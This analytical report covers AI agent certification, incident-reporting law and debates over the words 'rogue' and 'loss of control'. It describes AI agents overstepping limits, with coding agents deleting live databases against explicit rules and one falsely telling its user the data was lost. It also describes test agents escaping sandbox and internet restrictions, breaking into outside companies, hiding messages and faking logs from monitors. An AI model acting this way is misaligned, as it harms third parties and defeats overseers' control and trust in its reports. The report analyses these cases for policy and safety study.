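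The AIUC-1 certificate includes catastrophic misuse in its scope but provides most of its evidence about other things. A reasonable explanation is that most companies that seek it sell agents for ordinary office work. In November 2026 BlackLine, which makes accounting software, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A terrorist is unlikely to turn to accounting software for help with a nerve agent, and customers have more reason to worry about invented figures. If such a company relies on a frontier developer's model, the developer is also in a much better position to test the model for knowledge of weapons.

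### Who pays, and for what

Unlike most business standards, the Annex has a philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which has no product to sell to the companies that will be audited. It is paying for what the project page calls "independent, non-commercial research on the gravest risks". But the Cloud Security Alliance also lists three security companies, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, as backers of the charity that runs the project. Rubrik is the lead benefactor of a new centre for containing and recovering systems in the age of AI agents, and that centre is a stakeholder in the Annex. Members of the charity's advisory committee may join the group that writes the safeguards. They include people from frontier AI labs, who know the systems best but whose employers would have to meet the requirements. Nothing the Alliance has published shows that a backer has shaped a safeguard, but nobody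 can check this yet because the safeguards have not been published.

The Alliance wants companies both to adopt AI and to control it. Its chief executive, Jim Reavis, said in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) that the April announcements would help businesses "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". For many enterprise uses the two aims are compatible. They could conflict if an assessment found that nobody knew how to make a certain kind of system safe, because the useful advice would then be not to adopt it. None of the four phases includes a step for deciding that no audit can cover a given scenario.

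AIUC has more direct financial interests. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, though each vendor chooses its own auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave ratings that were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their own insurance business pays if a certified agent causes losses, so a lax certificate would cost them money.

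That reply is somewhat convincing for ordinary losses such as a data breach or a mistaken payment, but much less so for catastrophes. An insurer's losses are limited by the terms of its policies and, in the extreme, by the capital it holds. An agent that contributed to a pandemic could bankrupt AIUC, but so could a far smaller disaster, and beyond bankruptcy the company has no financial reason to distinguish between them. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to test most carefully for frequent, moderate harms, and the quarterly tests concentrate on these.

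Auditors earn fees from the scheme too. BSI, the British standards and certification company, sells the part of the AIUC-1 audit that covers policies and operational safeguards, and advertises it in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as independent evidence that supports confidence in AI agents. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC audits. In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. The two organisations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), and that term accurately describes most of what AIUC-1 tests.

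Vendors want certificates mainly because customers ask for them. Zeltser considers this the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1, and the Alliance recommends its broadest STAR option to companies that want "maximum market differentiation". Customers use certificates to choose suppliers and to decide what to examine more closely. A bank buying an accounting agent will ask about errors and leaks because it would bear the losses. It would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a society-wide disaster, so it has little commercial reason to pay extra for a supplier that guards against one. Philanthropic money can pay for writing the Annex's safeguards, but after December 2027 somebody will also have to pay for the audits.

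## How the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were classified

After an incident, companies, victims, journalists and regulators have to decide what to call it. Enough is public about four incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 to compare the terms they chose. Two involved deleted databases. In the other two, models that frontier developers were testing broke into outside companies' systems.

### Two deleted databases

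In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to separate live databases from development databases. The word "catastrophic" came from the agent, which called the deletion a "catastrophic failure" on its part when Lemkin questioned it.

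The other deletion happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a second-hand account. A coding agent from the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a problem with a login credential when it found another credential that allowed it to delete live data. It erased the production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and the cloud provider's system did not require confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken. Most headlines called it an AI gone rogue, but Brinsa prefers the more ordinary explanation that the credential allowed a deletion the rules prohibited.

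Neither confession is good evidence of severity or motive, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got round both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. About 93% of the tasks they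 discussed on the board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software. Hugging Face's security team stopped the activity on its servers and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. After an OpenAI security alert on 19 July, the company stopped the test runs. It connected them to the Hugging Face activity the next day and later locked away the model mainly responsible. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening.

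In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face incident "an unprecedented cyber incident". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought it was possibly the first of its kind. By late August OpenAI was describing it as a "warning shot" that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". That wording does not classify the event itself as a loss of control. The press was less careful, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that 17,600 recorded actions do not make a rogue AI, and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

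OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden code from a fictional target. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

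- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took several hundred rows of live data and deleted records, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most developers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, before PyPI's security software removed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
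- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

No person stopped any of these runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August. It could reach only two of the companies affected by the other three break-ins, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

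Anthropic then changed its classification. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). In September it called the models' behaviour misaligned and identified two faults, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. The July judgement had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also re-ran the research model that had stopped by itself, which had been the most reassuring example in July. It usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck.

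When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the old records, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic does not go as far as TechSpot, which wrote that the models "went rogue". It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the task, and it regards the behaviour as a more serious form of known faults.

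### What the companies had to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If death or serious injury is imminent, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature included four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
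- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The law does not define loss of control, but the third clause requires physical harm. A single broken wrist is enough, while a model that spreads across the world's servers without hurting anybody does not qualify. Summaries can leave out this requirement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives harm from losing control of an agent as an example but does not mention that the harm must be physical.

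Mission Local reports that an official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". This was clearly right for the first three clauses, because nobody was hurt and no known loss comes near $1 billion. It is less certain for the fourth, because an investigation published later that month by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The statute limits only the fourth clause to events outside an evaluation, although Mission Local describes the limit as covering the whole reporting duty. The limit may not exclude this case, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to find that the deception showed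 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and he has a good case. Under that bill, a safety incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but it did not have to injure anyone. One of the listed causes was a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

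- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, so a break-in without injuries fits the European rules much more easily than California's.

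It is unclear whether the European duty applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 takes effect once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. Anthropic's break-ins happened during the kind of test it runs before release, so it could also argue that the duty didn't apply.

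OpenAI did file a report on a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki and outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Outsiders cannot check who has filed in California because the state legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will publish summaries only from 2027.

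The database deletions fall largely outside both systems. The Replit deletion happened before either duty took effect. PocketOS is a deployer, while California places the duty on frontier developers.

### The FTC and Commission inquiries

The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked about security incidents and safeguards, requested marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make executives testify. The FTC is looking for breaches of consumer protection law, although the victims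 of the break-ins were mostly companies. The marketing materials could therefore matter a lot, because investigators could use them to compare what a developer promised with what its models did.

According to Brinsa, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also said in September that when companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That is roughly true of Anthropic's tests, in which people told a model to attack without limiting where it could do so, but not of Replit or PocketOS, whose agents broke explicit instructions. Ferguson's description also fits OpenAI's case poorly, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope".

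The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but she described the requests as covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

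The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It might then never have to decide whether anyone had lost control of a model as the Code defines it. California's attorney general is separately investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

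### Five definitions applied to the four cases

In the table, "stated" means the named source itself classified the case, and "reading" means the answer comes from applying the definition's wording to the facts above. The first row concerns the harm that occurred, but SB 53 defines a catastrophic *risk*, so an incident that did little damage could still reveal one.

| Definition | Replit | PocketOS | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
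|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) |
| EU Code: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes on a broad reading, which they reject (stated, Stix and colleagues) | Yes on the same broad reading (reading) | Yes by the wording, though the scale is doubtful (reading) | Arguable by the wording, though the scale is doubtful (reading) |
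| Apollo's three degrees | Deviation (stated, Stix and colleagues) | Deviation (reading) | Deviation by damage, closer to Bounded by difficulty of containment (reading) | Deviation (reading) |
| OWASP's "Rogue Agents" | Yes (stated, Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | Depends on whose summary one uses (reading) | Yes (reading) | A weak fit (reading) |

The first two definitions exclude every case, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The Hugging Face break-in meets part of California's definition, because the models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but it was too small to meet the rest. Of the four cases, it also comes closest to the Safety Report's definition, because nobody was directing the agents for several days. But OpenAI's staff could stop the runs once they understood what was happening.

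The Hugging Face case is the clearest new example of rogue agents under OWASP's entry, because the agents worked together outside their assigned purpose and hid some of what they did. Anthropic's models worked alone, hid nothing and kept to the exercise. The PocketOS agent, which nobody had compromised, counts as rogue under some suppliers' summaries of the entry but not others.

Apollo's scheme puts a nine-second deletion and a break-in by a coordinated group of agents in the same class. No public estimate puts the cost of the Hugging Face break-in near $1.4 billion, where the Bounded category begins. Measured by damage alone, the deletion might rank higher, since losing a live database and its backups can hurt a small company more than the theft of limited data hurt Hugging Face.

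### Frontier failures as lessons for ordinary businesses

Suppliers had been applying words associated with extreme risk to everyday corporate problems. In the summer of 2026, the companies that write policies about existential threats themselves had ordinary security failures, including exposed credentials, weak passwords, a misconfigured network and an early warning that nobody escalated. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that the Hugging Face case was mainly a failure of containment, and that the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine how such incidents turn out.

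The trade press then presented the incidents as lessons for companies that merely use AI. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) tells managers that an agent can cause trouble without being malicious, by pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody anticipated. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, published in CRN, Alspach (2026) collects similar advice from people at security firms, all of which sell this kind of help. They tell businesses to keep an inventory of their agents, record what each one does and limit what it can reach. One of them, Kristin Lowery of Optiv, calls agents' rogue behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern".

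Alspach cautions that the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test frontier models' hacking abilities. Unlike in ordinary office work, the test designers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but the test conditions did differ from normal use.

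The PocketOS incident is a better example for most businesses than the Hugging Face case. It involved a commercial product doing routine work, and the advice in CRN addresses the cause directly, because a credential with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. The Hugging Face case got far more attention but is much less relevant as a warning to a car rental supplier.

### Whether small damage makes a case minor

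One argument for calling all four cases minor is that damage is easier to measure than claims about what might have happened are to check. An agency that collected reports of every alarming event would struggle to find the important ones. The California emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Sceptics also doubt how much the models did by themselves. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* notes that neither developer's break-ins would have happened without prompting. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

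People who see the Hugging Face incident as an early warning can point out that the damage stayed small mostly because the agents were trying to find answers to a test. They had gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more harm with it. They also gained nothing from most of their effort. Many already had the hidden code but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it.

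The behaviour also appears repeatable. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models may act differently in a simulation, so neither figure is a reliable forecast, but 30% is too high to dismiss the original incident as a one-off.

Anthropic's incidents are evidence of recklessness, but they give little support to fears of a system with aims of its own. OpenAI's are more troubling in this respect because some of its agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking that Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2023. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

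The two deletions and the Hugging Face break-in also differ in how easily people could fix the cause. PocketOS could remove the dangerous credential, and Replit could separate its databases. OpenAI tried to fix the cause in early July by blocking a known route, withdrawing the agents' credentials and rebuilding the affected system, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another board and were back on the internet, and two days later they had working credentials for Hugging Face. That failed repair is the best reason to rank this case above the others, and a scale based only on damage would not count it. OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion after using what it had learned about the agents' actions to improve the monitor.

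## Whether wider use of the words improves practice or weakens attention to extreme risk

Managers who read about rogue agents may take precautions that would also help against a far more capable system. They may also come to associate "loss of control" with IT problems and pay less attention when someone uses it for a threat to humanity. Both effects could occur at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

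### Precautions that work at both scales

Stix and colleagues looked for measures against loss of control that policymakers could use now, before researchers agree on which abilities would make an AI system dangerous. They settled on three things that people can decide without understanding what happens inside the system:

- **Deployment context** is the combination of a task and a setting. An army that uses AI to transcribe archive documents runs a much smaller risk than one that uses it to select targets.
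- **Affordances** are the means by which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to open cloud accounts.
- **Permissions** are what people authorise the system to do with those means. An agent may be able to read a social media site, for example, without being allowed to post on it.

Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs each affordance, working out every action it would make possible, and then restricting permissions to the minimum. They class critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself as high-stakes settings, because a failure there could do severe harm and spread before anyone had time to respond. They say anyone deploying AI should check how a failure could cascade into other systems, and repeat this check at set intervals. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

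They wrote this advice for their two severe categories, not for mere Deviations, but minimal permissions would also have saved PocketOS's database. This is the best argument for businesses using the vocabulary of extreme risk. A company that limits an agent's access because it fears losing a week of orders also removes access that a more capable system could use to do far more harm, whether or not the company believes in that larger danger.

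The overlap shrinks as systems improve. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure for wider access for AI systems, including in high-stakes settings, because restrictions make a system less useful. They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant more access, or bypass the restrictions on their own. OpenAI's agents had already bypassed restrictions in 2026, when they reached the internet from a test that was meant to exclude it. A restriction that contains an ordinary coding agent may not contain a system that can find unknown flaws in the software enforcing it. For such a system, the most useful part of the advice may be not to deploy it in certain places, which is also the part that suppliers of AI agents have the least commercial reason to recommend.

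It is also unclear how much the words themselves improve practice. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, is much older than AI agents, and a security team can apply it without using the words "rogue" or "catastrophic". A frightening word may help the team get a budget, but this is a guess about how managers respond.

### Caution without a measured fall in harm

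There is some evidence that companies are being careful. According to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), they are limiting what agents can do, which systems they can reach and when a person must step in. The article cites a report by Infosys, an IT services firm, and HfS Research on 500 large companies. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents throughout the business. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

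The survey doesn't establish that companies are cautious because of "fear of rogue agents", the reason given in the article's subtitle. Infosys and HfS also mention weak governance, limited access to data, unclear accountability and cybersecurity, and only 16% of companies thought their security could readily handle threats specific to agents. A company may keep its agents on simple tasks because it isn't ready for anything harder. The figures also cover only one point in time, so they cannot show that companies became more careful. Only a third of the organisations in the EMA survey gave agents the minimum access they needed, so discomfort with broad access doesn't always lead organisations to limit it.

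Counting incidents will not show whether the caution has reduced harm. Suppose a company has 100 agents and its monitoring catches half of their serious failures. It records ten in a year, so there were about 20. The next year it has 400 agents, monitoring that catches every serious failure, and 20 recorded failures. The count has doubled, but the true rate has fallen from one failure for every five agents to one for every 20. A company that stopped monitoring would see its count fall to zero. This is a practical problem, because O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, reports that experts think agents could be taking unauthorised actions inside businesses without anyone knowing.

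A useful study would compare companies that had adopted a standard for agents with companies that had not but had similar monitoring and tasks. It would measure how much damage wrong decisions caused as well as how often they occurred. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Business Standard that the bigger challenge is to contain the "blast radius" of a wrong decision, for instance by using several specialised agents instead of one with full access. That could greatly reduce losses even if wrong decisions stayed as common. Neither the Infosys survey nor the two surveys of misbehaving agents made such a comparison, so for now there is evidence of adoption but not of reduced harm.

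### One field of AI safety or two

Some philosophers would go further than sharing words and stop separating research on catastrophes from research on ordinary harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or a terrorist attack. Many researchers would say they agree, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that in practice these researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes caused by future systems.

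Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue mainly that small and large harms often have the same causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. Some feared catastrophes are larger versions of familiar problems. For example, AI could undermine democratic processes so thoroughly that people permanently lose political power. If the field of AI safety covers only catastrophes, it automatically gives less priority to people who understand the smaller versions, and may miss ideas that would help with the larger ones. They add that a narrow definition lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

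They anticipate the objection that work on catastrophes would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspect it would not.

This reply assumes that funders can tell which work reduces more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on systems that exist. If funders support whatever shows the most merit, the work that is easiest to assess would therefore tend to get funded. For example, a funder will have better evidence for an audit of a hiring tool than for research on containing a system nobody has built, even if the containment research is worth more.

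Extreme risks may also need different research, institutions and timing. Researchers have to finish work on preventing an irreversible disaster before the first failure, and some of that work must concern systems that do not exist yet. Businesses have little commercial reason to pay for it, so the money usually has to come from a government or a charity. These are stronger reasons for reserved money and earlier deadlines than for a separate discipline. Researchers could still share methods and conferences while a funder set aside part of its budget for irreversible disasters.

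### Crying wolf

People who fear that wider use will dilute the words usually worry about false alarms, competition for resources, or people growing used to failure. Stix and colleagues warn of false alarms. Without a clear definition, they argue, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and others may then dismiss the real threat as remote and speculative.

If reports use "loss of control" for incidents such as a deleted database, officials may come to expect that any loss of control will be over within hours. They might then respond too slowly to a system that nobody could stop. They are less likely to stop believing the reports, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, because a deleted database is a real failure.

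The events of 2026 give little sign so far that wider use of the words has weakened attention to extreme risk. After a year in which companies and journalists had used them freely, the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents still led to inquiries by the FTC, the European Commission and California's attorney general. In September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. His post on X had more than 164 million views, according to Business Standard. Neither case is a real test, because the break-ins were serious enough to attract attention under any name, and nobody knows how people would have reacted if the words had kept a narrower meaning.

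### Concept creep

Psychologists have studied a similar change in other words for harm. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had all expanded "vertically", to milder cases, and "horizontally", to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include the behaviour of adults at work.

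In AI, vertical creep would mean using "loss of control" for an agent that someone switches off in a minute, as well as for a system nobody can stop. Horizontal creep would mean using "rogue" both for a system with aims of its own and for one that an attacker has hijacked.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiments. In five studies, 1,819 Americans saw mild examples, severe examples or a mixture of the two, concerning workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and then answered questions about the harm. In every study, people who had seen only mild examples considered the harm less serious than people who had seen severe ones. Dakin and colleagues also predicted that adding mild examples to severe ones would disproportionately reduce perceived seriousness, but the results did not consistently support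 this.

The mixture is closer to the situation with AI, because most people who read about deleted databases have also heard that AI might end humanity. So the stronger result fits a manager who sees "rogue agent" only in a supplier's brochure, and the weaker one a legislator who hears the word used in both senses.

Several other differences limit how far the theory applies to the AI terms. Concept creep begins with a severe meaning that later expands, but engineers already used "catastrophic" and "loss of control" for smaller events. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) links creep to a growing cultural sensitivity to harm and possibly to a decline in violence, while the AI terms have spread largely through laws, standards and marketing. A different cause could still have the same effect on readers. But people can judge a milder example of bullying against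 what they know from life, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

Broadening is not inevitable either. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, expected both words to have become milder between 1970 and 2018. They examined more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text. For each use, they scored the five words on either side by how unpleasant and intense people find them. The surrounding words had become more severe, partly because "disorder" and "symptom" appeared more often near "anxiety". Earlier research using the same method found that "trauma" had become milder. Applying the method to "loss of control" in security documents and AI research would show whether usage has changed in each field, but not whether readers care less.

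Concept creep can also do good. Haslam and colleagues point out that a wider concept can draw attention to harm that people used to ignore, and that people with broader ideas of mental illness view seeking help more favourably. Similarly, a manager who would have ignored an AI agent's odd behaviour might report it because a training course described it as going rogue.

### Competition for money and attention

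The second worry is about resources. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that widening a word for a problem does much harm to understanding, because speakers can always add detail. Spanish speakers, for example, use *dedos* for both fingers and toes without confusing them. She thinks widening a word matters mainly because it can affect which problems a community puts first.

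She describes two ways a word can affect this. It can arouse emotion, which makes people notice a problem and tell others about it. It can also invoke a commitment. If a university has promised to act against sexual harassment, its rector has to deal with whatever people accept as sexual harassment, however the rector feels about it. Similarly, a charity that has promised to fund work on catastrophic AI risk may find it harder to turn down a business continuity project once its partners call that catastrophic too. The Cloud Security Alliance's Annex, which has charitable funding and ordinary businesses as members, would be a good place to look for this effect. Her argument makes such a shift in funding plausible, but showing that it has happened would require records of what funders paid for before and after a definition widened. Total funding could also grow, since a dramatic word may attract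 money that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI safety at all.

The public debate has mostly been about the opposite concern, that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, disputes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines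 in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms. The result closest to a distraction effect was in the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the third study, which was larger, the rating rose slightly,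 but this could easily be chance.

These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger must mean less about another. They don't show whether everyday use of "catastrophic" weakens concern about extinction, because Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of extreme stories on concern about ordinary harms. Concern about extinction may be easier to weaken than concern about ordinary harms, since people in the third study already thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Ratings given after reading five headlines are also little guide to how a funder or a ministry divides its budget over several years.

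A direct test would use the design of Dakin and colleagues. One group would read a story about a deleted database that calls the incident a "loss of control", and another would read the same story with the incident called an "agent error". Both groups would then say how urgently governments should prepare for an AI system that nobody can stop.

Separate research communities could make competition worse, and there is evidence that they exist. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keyword counts to classify papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, then mapped co-authorship. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps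 of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The separation is real but less stark than the first figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed because their work contained keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. They also acknowledge that people who never write together may still read each other's work.

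A more basic limitation for the question of dilution is that the study compares safety researchers with ethics researchers, while the businesses that have adopted "rogue" and "loss of control" mostly deal with corporate security. The study also does not track money. It counts "loss of control" as a safety keyword, so it would not distinguish a field that kept the phrase for extreme events from one that had begun using it for small ones.

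The British and US governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. British ministers said their institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Commerce Department emphasised national security and American innovation.

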